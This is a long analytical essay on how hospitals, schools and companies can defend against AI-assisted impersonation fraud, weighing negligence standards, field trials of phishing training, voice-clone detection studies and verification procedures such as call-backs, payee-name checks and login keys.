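The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, is writing guidance for a much wider audience. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that follows the structure of NIST's general cybersecurity framework, from governance through to recovery after an attack. Its three parts cover securing an organisation's own AI, using AI for defence, and resilience against attackers who use AI. The part on resilience, "Thwart", includes the threat of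 spear-phishing, fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* infers from this a need for updated training and automated defences.

"Thwart" suits a target institution better than the EU AI Act does, because it applies even to an organisation that uses no AI. But it is far from being law. The underlying framework is voluntary, and the current draft will be followed by what NIST calls the "initial public draft" and then a final version. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. In mid-November it was still reviewing comments, according to the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*. The page's title now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

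| Document | Whom it covers | Status | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 13(b)(2)(B) | Companies with publicly traded US shares | Binding | In force |
| SEC report on nine companies | The same companies | Explains the statute | Issued October 2018 |
| Part 500 | Financial firms that NYDFS supervises | Binding | Fully in force since 1 November 2025 |
| NYDFS letter on AI | The same firms | Advice on meeting Part 500 | Issued October 2024, and NYDFS still referred to it in May 2026 |
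| NYDFS advisory on telephone deception | The same firms | Advice | Issued February 2026 |
| NYDFS letters on heightened threats and frontier AI | The same firms | Advice, partly beyond Part 500 | Issued May 2026 |
| NIST profile, including "Thwart" | Any organisation | Voluntary | Preliminary draft of December 2025 |

The invented British hospital is not in this table. Its board should probably follow the advice anyway, because a judge deciding what was reasonable may look at what a careful regulator was recommending at the time. The board also needs some way to decide for itself whether to take a precaution that is expensive or that no regulator has mentioned.

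### How much care is reasonable

The best-known method comes from an American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The attendant who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of preventing the accident (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

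That version assumes the precaution works perfectly. When it only reduces the risk, the fair comparison is between its cost and the reduction in expected loss.

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of losing $5 million to an impersonator, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A call-back check on large payments would stop 80% of these frauds, reducing the expected loss by $80,000 a year. The check would cost $30,000 a year in staff time and delay, which is $50,000 less than the reduction, so reasonable care requires it under Hand's test.

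The 2% is the weak point of the calculation, since nobody has measured it.

| Yearly chance of the $5 million loss | Expected saving from the check | Does the test require it at $30,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $10,000 | No |
| 0.5% | $20,000 | No |
| 0.75% | $30,000 | Exactly balanced |
| 2% | $80,000 | Yes |
| 5% | $200,000 | Yes |

Estimates from the public evidence fall on both sides of the line. In one year, 47% of large British businesses noticed an impersonation attempt. If each of them faced one serious attempt, and about 1.2% of attempts succeed (a rough estimate from the New York indictment), the company's yearly chance of a successful attack is a little under 0.6% and it may skip the check. If the true number of victims in the New York case was three times higher, the chance is about 1.7% and the company must have the check. This calculation is very rough because the two sources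 measure different things. Even so, a board can't claim to know the chance to within a factor of three.

Uncertainty does not by itself excuse the company. Suppose the directors think the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The average is 2%, and the expected saving is still $80,000, because the saving rises in proportion to the chance. The directors cannot settle on the lower figure merely because nobody can disprove it. If losing $5 million would close the company, they have reason to spend more than the formula suggests, because the formula leaves out the further harm of closing.

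The other inputs are guesses too. If the check stopped only 30% of frauds, it would save no more than it cost. The test also limits how much security anyone can demand. Once the first check is in place, the remaining expected loss is $20,000 a year, so a second check costing $30,000 would fail the test even if it stopped every remaining fraud.

L includes losses that fall on other people. The company's accountants will count the money it might lose, but if the same deception could expose patients' records, L should include the harm to patients too. Here a legal duty requires more than ordinary business prudence, and an institution is most likely to spend too little on preventing these losses unless someone makes it spend more.

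Judges seldom do this arithmetic, and they usually tell jurors only to ask what a reasonable person would have done. Jurors answer that question after the money is gone, when an attack that had a 2% chance of happening can easily seem to have been certain. A board can protect itself a little by recording its estimate and reasons before an attack.

### Whether this blames the victim

Many people will find it offensive to search a defrauded hospital's procedures for faults, because the criminals chose the hospital, studied its staff and lied to them. After any successful fraud, an investigator can find some check that would have stopped it, so a duty to take care can turn into a duty never to be deceived. Institutions that expect blame may also keep quiet about attacks, and managers may pass the blame down to the clerk who was deceived.

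These are good reasons to judge an institution by what it knew beforehand, and to examine its procedures before the employee who followed them, but they don't show that it owed nothing. If a help desk gives a stranger the password to patients' records, the stranger has wronged both the hospital and the patients. The hospital may also have wronged the patients, though that wouldn't reduce the stranger's guilt. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner was likewise a victim, seeking compensation from those who had set the barge adrift. Hand's court made the owner bear part of the loss because its attendant was absent.

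The objection does succeed in one kind of case, where a sole owner loses only her own money and no customer, employee or creditor suffers. She owed the precaution to nobody. She may have been unwise, but calling her negligent would only insult her. Whether her bank should refund her and whether a bank or phone network could have prevented the fraud more cheaply are separate questions.

### What a small school or charity can fairly be held to

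A primary school's bursar could be tricked by the head teacher's cloned voice into sending £8,000. At the same 2% chance, a check that stops 80% of such frauds saves £128 a year on average. Almost any detection software would cost more than that, but telephone checks can cost less. If calling a supplier back takes five minutes of a bursar's time at £20 an hour, each call costs about £1.67, and twenty calls a year cost about £33.

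Even that may be too many calls. British businesses as a whole reported impersonation about a quarter as often as large ones did. If the school's chance is also a quarter as high, at 0.5% instead of 2%, the calls save £32, slightly less than they cost. The bursar could instead call back only when a large payment is going to a new or changed account. Five such calls a year would cost about £8 and cover most of the money at risk.

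Pupils' records need separate treatment because the harm a stranger can do with a child's address or safeguarding file does not depend on the size of the school's budget. Article 32 applies to both village schools and banks, although it allows them to take account of cost. A strict rule for resetting passwords costs very little, so a school would find it hard to justify not having one.

Some legislators have tried to scale the standard to an organisation's size. A Texas law in force since September 2025 protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a data breach if they maintain a security programme suited to their size. For the smallest, that means little more than password rules and appropriate staff training. The law covers neither payment fraud nor institutions that aren't businesses, such as schools, but its approach would suit both. It would be unfair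 to expect a charity with one part-time bookkeeper to have a bank's fraud department, but reasonable to expect its trustees to have told the bookkeeper in writing that nobody will ever be in trouble for ringing back to check a request.

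## Training staff, and what the experiments show

Most institutions already train their staff to resist deception. New York's financial regulator recommends it, and the Texas law calls for it even in the smallest businesses. Six field studies, which together followed more than 70,000 employees at work, have tested whether such training works. All six used emails, so they offer only indirect evidence about telephone calls like the hospital clerk's.

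### What each kind of training is for

The annual course is the most familiar kind of training. Staff watch videos online, answer a short quiz and get a record of completion. The aim is to add to their knowledge, in the hope that they will remember it when an attack comes months later.

Simulated phishing means sending staff harmless fake lures to measure or train their response. Institutions use it to keep staff alert between courses and to track the share who click. At many institutions, an employee who clicks the link lands on a web page that explains the test and points out the warning signs. Researchers call this embedded training, and the theory is that people learn best just after a mistake. An employee who ignored the email gets no lesson, even if she ignored it only because she was busy.

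Organisations usually give all their staff the same security training. Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025), in *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, interviewed 16 employees of a multinational company and then surveyed 93 people in human resources and accounting at nine organisations. Human resources staff faced job applications containing malware and messages from people posing as executives, while accounting staff faced invoice fraud and password theft. Many found their training too generic and wanted short sessions built on realistic scenarios. Their preferences don't show that such sessions work, but a payments clerk plainly has more use for a lesson on fraudulent requests to change bank details than for one on parcel delivery scams.

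### A trial at a San Diego hospital

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test, which covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital sent each employee one fake email in each of eight months between January and October 2023. It used ten different emails, including one claiming that the security team had suspended the employee's Outlook account and another announcing a change to the vacation policy.

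The hospital randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups for the whole study. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got a lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them. Different employees also received the emails in different orders. This matters because if everyone gets a hard email in January and an easy one in June, the click rate will fall even if nobody has learned anything.

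Trained staff did slightly better. On a simple average across the ten emails, the control group clicked about 14% of the time and the trained groups about 12%. The difference was 1.7 percentage points, or about two fewer clicks for every 100 people sent an email. The study included so many employees that chance is an unlikely explanation. Ho and colleagues also report the result as a 9.5% lower likelihood of failing, which sounds more impressive but describes the same small effect.

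The choice of email made far more difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on the Outlook message, while 30.8% clicked on the one about vacations. Training had no visible effect on responses to the vacation email, which 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group fell for. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked on at least one of the emails.

The annual course did no better. Every employee had to take one, so there was no untrained group, but people had finished it at different times. If the course taught them something that faded, those who had just taken it should have clicked less than those who were overdue. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the course and whether they clicked. The course could still have given everyone a small permanent benefit, but learning that never fades would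 be unusual.

One reason for the poor results is that few employees studied the lessons. More than half of visits to a lesson ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the lesson in only 24% of visits. They closed the page at once in 37% to 51% of visits, depending on the type of lesson.

Average click rates were almost identical across the four types of lesson, between 11.9% and 12.2%. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who received one without finishing it. But employees chose whether to finish, and the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because employees who finished a page of reading showed no such advantage. This is a fair point, but answering every question in an exercise takes more patience than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so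 the employees who finished an exercise may have been more careful than those who finished the reading. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem because the hospital assigned them at random.

The test emails came from a vendor's library in 2023, and staff failed by clicking, which is a much smaller mistake than sending money. Attackers can now use AI to tailor a message to each recipient's job, so the hospital's more tempting emails are probably a better guide to current attacks than the ones that were easy to spot.

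### Results from other workplaces

An earlier study had found that lessons could do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months in 2019 and 2020. Half got a voluntary lesson whenever they took a dangerous action, such as typing a password into a fake site, and half got no lesson. The half with lessons took 2,730 dangerous actions, against 2,155 in the other half. Answers to a questionnaire suggest a reason. Among those who remembered the lesson, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the company had caught a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

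The same research group later tested what makes training work. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three fake emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks in 2021. Some who failed got a lesson, some got only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training, and some got neither. Among employees who failed at least once, 7.9% of those who got neither went on to fail all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who got lessons and 1.5% of those who got warnings. These percentages represent only about ten, one and two people, so the exact sizes mean little. Still, the warning worked about as well as the lesson, and the researchers conclude that the benefit comes from reminding people of the threat and that the content adds little. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice brought no significant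 improvement, and neither did promising staff a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, trained staff before testing them instead of waiting for them to fail a test. The 12,511 participants worked at an American financial technology firm, and each received one fake email. Of those who had taken a course, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of those who had not. Neither this difference nor the difference in how many reported the email was statistically significant. In an earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), they had announced that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. In the full paper, the reporting rates are 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% with none, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

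The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The firm had to train nearly everyone for legal reasons, so only 462 employees went untrained. With a group that small, the uncertainty in the comparison is almost three percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a benefit as large as the one in San Diego. There was also weak evidence that training helped more against difficult emails than easy ones. That would be valuable if confirmed, but probably fewer than 200 untrained employees received a difficult email.

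*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) is the newest analysis but uses the oldest emails, from 17 tests of 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. It estimates that clicking and then seeing a lesson raised an employee's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The range is wide because it is hard to separate the effect of a click from some people's greater tendency to click. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the data cannot show whether the lessons did harm or only failed to undo harm done by the click itself. The design of the lessons did seem to matter, as the increase almost disappeared when a lesson discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and also urged people to report suspicious emails.

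Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues report the most favourable result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025). They followed about 1,300 employees of 20 companies under one European owner through 2024. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months. It is unclear whether training caused the drop, because there was no untrained group for comparison and the failure rates of individual test emails ranged from zero to 36%.

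Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who failed once never did so again. They credit the immediate feedback, but chance alone could produce that figure. Across the year, 5.1% of the fake emails succeeded. If every employee received ten emails and had a 5.1% chance of failing each one, with no learning, about 78% of those who failed would do so only once. A more useful finding is that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about a quarter of the failures. An institution that can train only some of its staff could start with them.

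| Study | Employees tested at work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 at a hospital, 2023 | Random groups, one without lessons | 1.7 percentage points fewer clicks with lessons |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 at a large company, 2019–20 | Random groups, half without lessons | 27% more dangerous actions with lessons |
| Lain and colleagues | 4,554 at a large company, 2021 | Random groups, some without lessons | Fewer repeated failures, but a warning did as well |
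| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 at a financial firm, 2024–25 | Random groups, only 462 people untrained | No significant effect |
| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 at a university, 2016–20 | Statistical adjustment, nobody without lessons | 1.4 to 7.1 points more clicking after a click and lesson |
| Tóth and colleagues | About 1,300 at 20 companies, 2024 | Before and after, nobody untrained | Failures fell from 8.5% to about 4.2% |

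The studies that assigned staff to groups at random deserve the most weight. In those studies, training seems to have little or no effect, with probably a small benefit when it works mainly as a reminder. By contrast, a brief warning above a suspicious email cut dangerous actions by two-thirds in the 15-month study. That result may slightly overstate the benefit of warnings, because the company put them only on its own fake emails and staff could have learned to associate them with tests.

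### Staff reports as an early warning

Employees may be more useful for reporting deceptive emails than for resisting them. In the 15-month study, the company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. On average, about 10% of the reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these figures, Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 employees, the company would get between 8 and 25 reports, and very probably one in the first five minutes. Its security staff could then delete the message from everyone else's inbox.

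The reports also helped detect real attacks. In five months, employees sent in 918 real phishing emails, which led the researchers to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 messages. About 68% of all reports were correct, and software sorted most of them, leaving one or two a day for a person to examine. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told they had been right reported more.

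Staff do not always report an email before someone clicks on it. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 of their emails, and the report came first for nine of them. It typically came about half an hour before the click, which leaves little time for someone to read the report and decide what to do. Training made no significant difference here either.

This defence works best when many people receive the same message. Only the hospital clerk received the call, so no colleague could have reported it first. Reporting would still help the next target, because a clerk who hangs up on someone posing as the chief executive and tells nobody leaves the caller free to try the payroll office.

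### Whether people can recognise a cloned voice

The listening experiments tested people judging recordings, not employees handling requests at work. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified an AI-generated voice as AI only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would score 50%. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), listeners were consistently biased towards labelling clones as human, even though the clones were made with cheap tools.

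A clerk at work has a harder task in some ways, since nobody has asked her to listen for a fake and the caller is giving her something else to think about. But she may know the chief executive's voice well, which might help. The real cases are mixed, since the Ferrari executive doubted a familiar voice but Fideuram's chairman did not.

*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech But Does Not Improve Behavioral Discrimination* (2026) reports that brief training did not make listeners better at telling real speech from synthetic speech, although recordings of their brain activity afterwards showed different responses to the two. The researchers hope that longer or better-designed training could make use of this brain response. It might, but staff cannot act on a difference they are not aware of, and developers of speech models will keep removing the flaws that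 such training would teach staff to hear.

A small trial of a course that includes deepfakes had a better result, but it measured something easier. In *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2026) divided 51 student volunteers into three groups. After half an hour of study, those who used the researchers' own course averaged 93% on a 25-question quiz, against 85% for a commercial course and 82% for no training. The best group answered about three more questions correctly than the untrained group. Qu and colleagues did not report a separate score for deepfakes, and a quiz taken straight after a lesson shows little about how someone will act later at work.

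### AI-written emails and AI-run calls

Experiments with AI-made attacks have also relied mainly on volunteers. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. When the emails were ordinary phishing messages, 12% of recipients clicked. When an AI system had researched each recipient and written the email, 54% clicked, the same as for emails by human experts. Most of the gain probably came from personal detail, which human fraudsters have always been able to add, but which AI makes practical to add to every message.

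Another group of researchers built an automated telephone caller that year and tested it on 240 participants. It persuaded many of them to reveal sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. The participants were role-playing with invented secrets, so they had less reason to be careful than employees protecting real ones. But the caller did not imitate a voice they knew, which would have made it more persuasive.

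None of the studies described here tested unsuspecting employees with a cloned-voice call at work. That test would matter most to the hospital, but employers are understandably reluctant to run it. During the 15-month study, the company planned a test using a fake email impersonating a chief executive, but cancelled it because the email caused so much confusion inside the company.

### Why one failure can be enough

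An attacker may need only one employee's password to get into a computer network. Suppose he emails 100 employees and each has a 2% chance of giving theirs away. The chance that all 100 resist is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so he has an 87% chance of getting at least one password. If training halved the individual failure rate to 1%, a far larger improvement than the one in San Diego, he would still have a 63% chance.

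| Individual failure rate | Chance of at least one failure among 10 staff | Among 100 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 12% (average with lessons in San Diego) | 72% | Almost certain |
| 14% (average without lessons) | 78% | Almost certain |

With 100 targets, the institution would need an individual failure rate of about 0.1% to reduce the attacker's chance of success to 10%. The average failure rate was not close to that in any of the field studies.

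The calculation assumes that employees fail independently, but they all read the same email, which may be convincing or not. If half of an attacker's emails fool nobody and the other half fool 4% of recipients, the average failure rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one failure falls to about 49%. It falls further if the first person to notice warns the others. Differences between employees raise the chance slightly. If 20 of the 100 each have a 10% chance of failing and the rest have none, it is 88% rather than 87%. So 87% is a rough guide, and probably too high for a single email sent to an alert workforce, though an attacker can send more than one.

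Training reduces risk more when the attacker has a single target. If only the hospital's clerk can make the payment, halving the clerk's chance of being fooled halves the risk from that call. Halving the failure rate also halves the expected number of stolen passwords, which is worthwhile if each one takes a day to fix.

### What to buy training for, and how to measure it

An institution can reasonably buy training to tell staff what to do when a request arrives, remind them that attacks happen and get them to report what they see. It should not pay much for a promise that staff will recognise fakes. The hospital's clerk should learn how to make a call-back check, and that the chief executive has agreed in advance not to be annoyed by one. The clerk could rehearse that call in ten minutes. The field studies did not test such rehearsals, so this advice is based on how the frauds worked.

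It also makes sense to focus training on the staff whose jobs carry the most risk. A hospital that puts 5,000 employees through a half-hour course each year, at £20 an hour, spends £50,000 in wages plus the vendor's fee. A 20-minute rehearsal for the 30 people who can release payments or reset passwords costs £200 in wages.

The click rate is a poor measure of success because it depends largely on how hard the chosen emails are to recognise as phishing. Rozema and Davis rated the difficulty of each of their emails on a NIST scale, based on how many warning signs it contained and how well its story fitted the recipient's work. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. A manager with a target of 2% can meet it by sending easier emails. A fair test of the training needs emails of similar difficulty and a randomly chosen comparison group that has not yet been trained.

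Measuring the effect of training also requires a lot of people. Ho and colleagues calculated that they would need 2,095 employees in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, about three times the effect they eventually found. A school or a medium-sized company is too small to measure the effect of its own course on clicks, and would do better to rely on the published trials.

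Such an institution can measure its procedures instead. It can measure how long it takes for someone to report a fake email, or count how many of last year's changes to suppliers' bank details have a recorded call-back. It can also ask a supplier to request a change of account and see whether anyone rings to confirm it. Staff should know that such tests take place and that nobody will be punished for failing one. Somebody senior should be ready to stop a test that causes trouble.

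### Whether a completed course is proof of care

Training completion records show that an institution gave its staff some information, but they are weak evidence that it protected anyone. In San Diego, about 84% of employees were up to date with the annual course at any given time, and there was no detectable relationship between being up to date and clicking on phishing links. A regulator may still require the course, in which case the institution has to run it and keep the records.

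Beyond that, the weight given to a training record should depend on what the training contained. The training is part of a real precaution if the hospital taught its clerk to call back, gave the clerk time to do so and checked that people did. The record counts for very little if the hospital showed a video about suspicious emails every spring and let one person release £180,000 on the basis of an incoming call.

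The hospital also should not use the training certificate against the clerk. More than half of the San Diego employees clicked on at least one fake email within eight months, most of them after years of annual courses. People are usually fooled at least once even after training, so one mistake is no evidence that this clerk was careless.

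## Checking requests without relying on recognising a fake

A call-back to the chief executive would have stopped the hospital fraud without anyone having to recognise a clone. The same check catches ordinary fraud, and most payment fraud still involves no imitation of a voice or face. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), an American body for corporate finance staff, surveyed 465 professionals in January 2026. Among organisations that had faced payment fraud in the previous year, 70% named fraudulent email as a source and 7% named a deepfake attempt (AFP, 2026).

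### An urgent payment

The request for £180,000 contained two claims: that the chief executive wanted the hospital to pay, and that the account belonged to the supplier. Each needs its own check, because a real chief executive can pass on a criminal's account number in good faith. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Order | Check | Who performs it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ring the chief executive on the number in the staff directory | Clerk | Five minutes, or until the chief executive answers |
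| 2 | Ring the supplier on the number in the purchasing file | Clerk or buyer | Five to thirty minutes in office hours |
| 3 | Compare the payee's name with the name on the account | Bank's software | Seconds |
| 4 | Approve the payment after finding the order for the scanner | Manager outside the clerk's team | Minutes to a few hours |
| 5 | Hold the first payment to a new account | Finance system | One working day |

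Starting these checks late on a Friday would have delayed the payment until at least Monday. A real supplier might have complained, but would probably not have sold the scanner to someone else over the weekend.

The first two steps are call-back checks. Nacha (2024), the body that writes the rules for American bank-to-bank transfers, warns that fraudsters can fake the number shown on the recipient's screen. Dialling a number already on file avoids that problem because the call goes to whoever controls that number. An attacker who has hijacked the chief executive's mobile number could still answer, so for very large sums the clerk should also call the executive's office.

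The evidence for call-backs comes from individual cases, which show that a call can expose a fraud but not how often it does. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes a deepfake video call in which a supposed chief financial officer asked for an urgent payment. The attempt failed because the company's "stop, think and ask" policy required further validation. FM magazine's *How accountants can combat the rising threat of deepfake fraud* describes a finance employee in China's Shaanxi province who paid 1.86 million yuan (about $258,000) after a fake video of her boss. She rang him to verify the transaction only after paying, but police were able to freeze much of the money.

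The simplest way for a call-back to fail is for staff to ring a number the attacker supplied. One company in AFP's survey received new bank details from someone posing as a client, and its accounts staff "confirmed" them by ringing the number in the email. The company avoided a loss only because its system failed to save the new details and the criminal's account could not accept the wire transfer it later sent. Other respondents asked for confirmation in the same email thread as the request.

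J.P. Morgan warns its business customers that fraud can succeed even when an employee calls a supplier's real number to check a requested change. In its example, the supplier's accounts department refers the question by email to the supplier's chief financial officer. A criminal who controls that email account approves the change, and the employee never speaks to the person responsible.

A check can also come too late. At another company in the survey, someone entered a supplier's new bank details before the treasury team could confirm them. Software can block payments to a changed account until a second employee records the confirmation call.

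#### Payee-name checks

A payee-name check compares the name typed by the payer with the name on the receiving account. British banks run more than two million of these checks a day, and euro-area banks have had to offer them since October 2025. According to the ECB, the euro area's central bank, the European system shows the payer "match", "close match", "no match" or "other" before they confirm the payment.

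Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that the check is good at stopping fraud in which a criminal gives the name of a payee the victim knows but a different account number. If the hospital's clerk had typed the real supplier's name, the bank would probably have shown a mismatch. The check is little use if the attacker supplies a matching company name and account, as may have happened in the emails to Fideuram's chairman. The British service covers only two domestic payment systems, so it would not have checked a transfer to Hong Kong.

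There is some statistical evidence for name checks. The British Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) cites figures from Pay.UK, which operates the service. Since the launch, claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59%, and losses from some types of fraud by 20% to 40%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reported only "some evidence" that the check had slowed the growth of some scams.

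The payee name on a genuine payment often fails to match the name on the account. In the first month of the European system, about 80% of 180 million checks through a major French service produced a full or partial match, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* attributes mismatches to trading names, names that software cuts short, and accounts that collect money for someone else. A clerk who sees harmless mismatches every day will learn to ignore them. It helps to record the exact account name once somebody has verified a supplier, so that a later mismatch is worth investigating.

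#### Second approvals, holds and code words

Dual approval adds protection if the second person checks something the first did not. In one case in AFP's survey, fake invoices sent from a supplier's hacked email account passed every normal approval step. Each approver may have seen a tidy invoice and an earlier signature. The hospital's second approver should start with the purchasing records and ask the radiology department whether anyone has ordered a scanner.

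Hospitals often use a similar rule, with two nurses checking a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that two checks led to fewer errors than one. This is a reason to ask what the second signer did before counting the signature as a second check.

Holding a payment gives people time to complete the other checks. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the next business day and must need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. The hospital can't rely on its bank to suspect fraud, but it can impose its own one-day hold on first payments to new accounts.

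The best evidence on bank holds covers them only as part of a larger package of measures. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) studied British scams in which customers authorise a payment themselves. The monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the year after October 2024, when refunds for many victims became compulsory, than in 2023. Banks had added payment delays, better monitoring, clearer warnings and specialist staff to talk to customers, and Frontier Economics could not isolate the effect of any one measure. The figures cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, so they are only a rough guide for a hospital. The evaluation found only limited evidence that the extra friction caused material wider harm, which should reassure a finance director worried about delay.

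Expert advice is the only support for code words. FM magazine's experts suggest agreeing a secret word that an impostor would not know. It takes seconds to use, but people forget such words, write them in emails or say them to the wrong caller. A code word, used in addition to a call-back, could help a small team that often makes urgent decisions by telephone. The Ferrari executive's question about a book worked like an improvised code word, with the advantage that nobody had written it down.

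### A password or access reset

Suppose a caller with a senior doctor's voice tells the hospital's help desk that she has lost her phone and cannot log in. The help-desk worker should end the call and ring the number in the doctor's personnel record, which takes about five minutes. The worker should not accept a date of birth, staff number or manager's name as proof, because an attacker can often find or buy those.

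If she really has lost her phone, she can show her staff pass at the security desk. Or the worker can ring her manager on a number already on file, and the manager can confirm the request after seeing her in person. That might take half an hour on site, or up to a day for someone who works from home. After the reset, the system should notify every address and number on her record and block the most sensitive functions until the next day.

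A doctor locked out of a patient's record at night may need it urgently. A colleague who is already logged in can open the record, or the ward can keep an emergency login that expires after a few hours and alerts the security team when used. Without an option like these, the help desk will make exceptions that attackers will also ask for.

In a lawsuit filed in 2025, the manufacturer Clorox alleges that help-desk staff at its contractor Cognizant gave a caller new passwords without verifying the caller's identity. Clorox puts the damage from the 2023 attack that followed at about $380 million. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, not to manage cybersecurity. By Clorox's account, the caller just asked for a password, so the attack did not depend on a convincing voice clone.

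The hospital can make stolen passwords much less useful by giving staff login keys that cannot be passed to an impostor. The key may be a small device or a credential built into a phone or computer. When the doctor registers the key, it creates two linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to the hospital's login system. At each login, the system sends a fresh random challenge, the browser adds the website's address, and the key signs both with the secret number. If an attacker lures the doctor to a fake login page, the address is wrong, so the key produces nothing the real site will accept.

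The doctor also has no code to read out over the telephone. Xavier (2025) notes in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* that attackers can trick people into revealing one-time codes and use them at once.

The evidence for these keys is stronger than for most other checks. In 2018 Google reported no confirmed takeovers of its employees' work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring keys for a workforce of more than 85,000. In 2022 the internet company Cloudflare reported that three employees had typed their passwords into a fake login page, but the attackers could not get in because they lacked the keys. Both companies were describing their own security, but the protection comes from how the key works and does not depend on an employee noticing anything. That protection is lost if the help desk will register a new key for a stranger, so an institution that buys keys also has to fix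 its reset procedure.

### A remote job application

In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired a software engineer who had passed a background check, reference checks and four video interviews. The new employee was a North Korean operative using a stolen American identity and an AI-enhanced photograph. Security software caught the operative loading malware within hours of the work laptop's arrival, according to *Your Next Data Breach May Start With A Job Interview* (Lee, 2026).

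The background check probably failed because it examined a real person's record. It could show that this person existed and had no criminal convictions, but not that they were the person on the screen. An employer has to check that the documents, the face in the interview and the person who starts work all match.

Lee recommends authenticating documents when candidates apply, checking during interviews that a live person is on camera, and verifying identity again before making an offer. The recruiter should ring former employers on numbers found independently of the CV, since an impostor can list a false referee, just as a fraudulent email can give a false telephone number. This might add a day or two. Lee also suggests asking candidates to move the camera or do something unpredictable, which takes seconds but is a weak test against live deepfakes.

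A better check, which most employers could afford, is to meet the successful candidate once before the job starts. Someone from human resources can compare the person with the identity document and a picture kept from the interview, then hand over the laptop. This would perhaps take a day and cost a train fare, in a hiring process that already takes weeks. It would also make it harder to run "laptop farms", where accomplices keep employers' computers online so that workers abroad appear to be in the country. American authorities announced searches of 29 of these farms in June 2025.

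The IT department should then limit the new employee's access for the first few weeks and watch for unusual software. KnowBe4's experience supports that precaution, but the rest of this procedure is based on advice and common sense, and no trials show how many impostors it would stop.

### When someone waives the checks

If an institution has three independent checks and each misses 10% of frauds, 0.1% of frauds will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

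Now suppose a senior person waives all three checks in 20% of cases. Every fraud in that group gets through, along with 0.1% of the rest. The total is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.001) = 0.2008, or about 20%.

| Arrangement | Frauds that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks, no waivers | 1 |
| Three checks, but one approver always copies another | 10 |
| Three independent checks, waived in 20% of cases | About 201 |
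| The same, but each check misses only 5% | About 200 |
| The original checks, waived in 5% of cases | About 51 |

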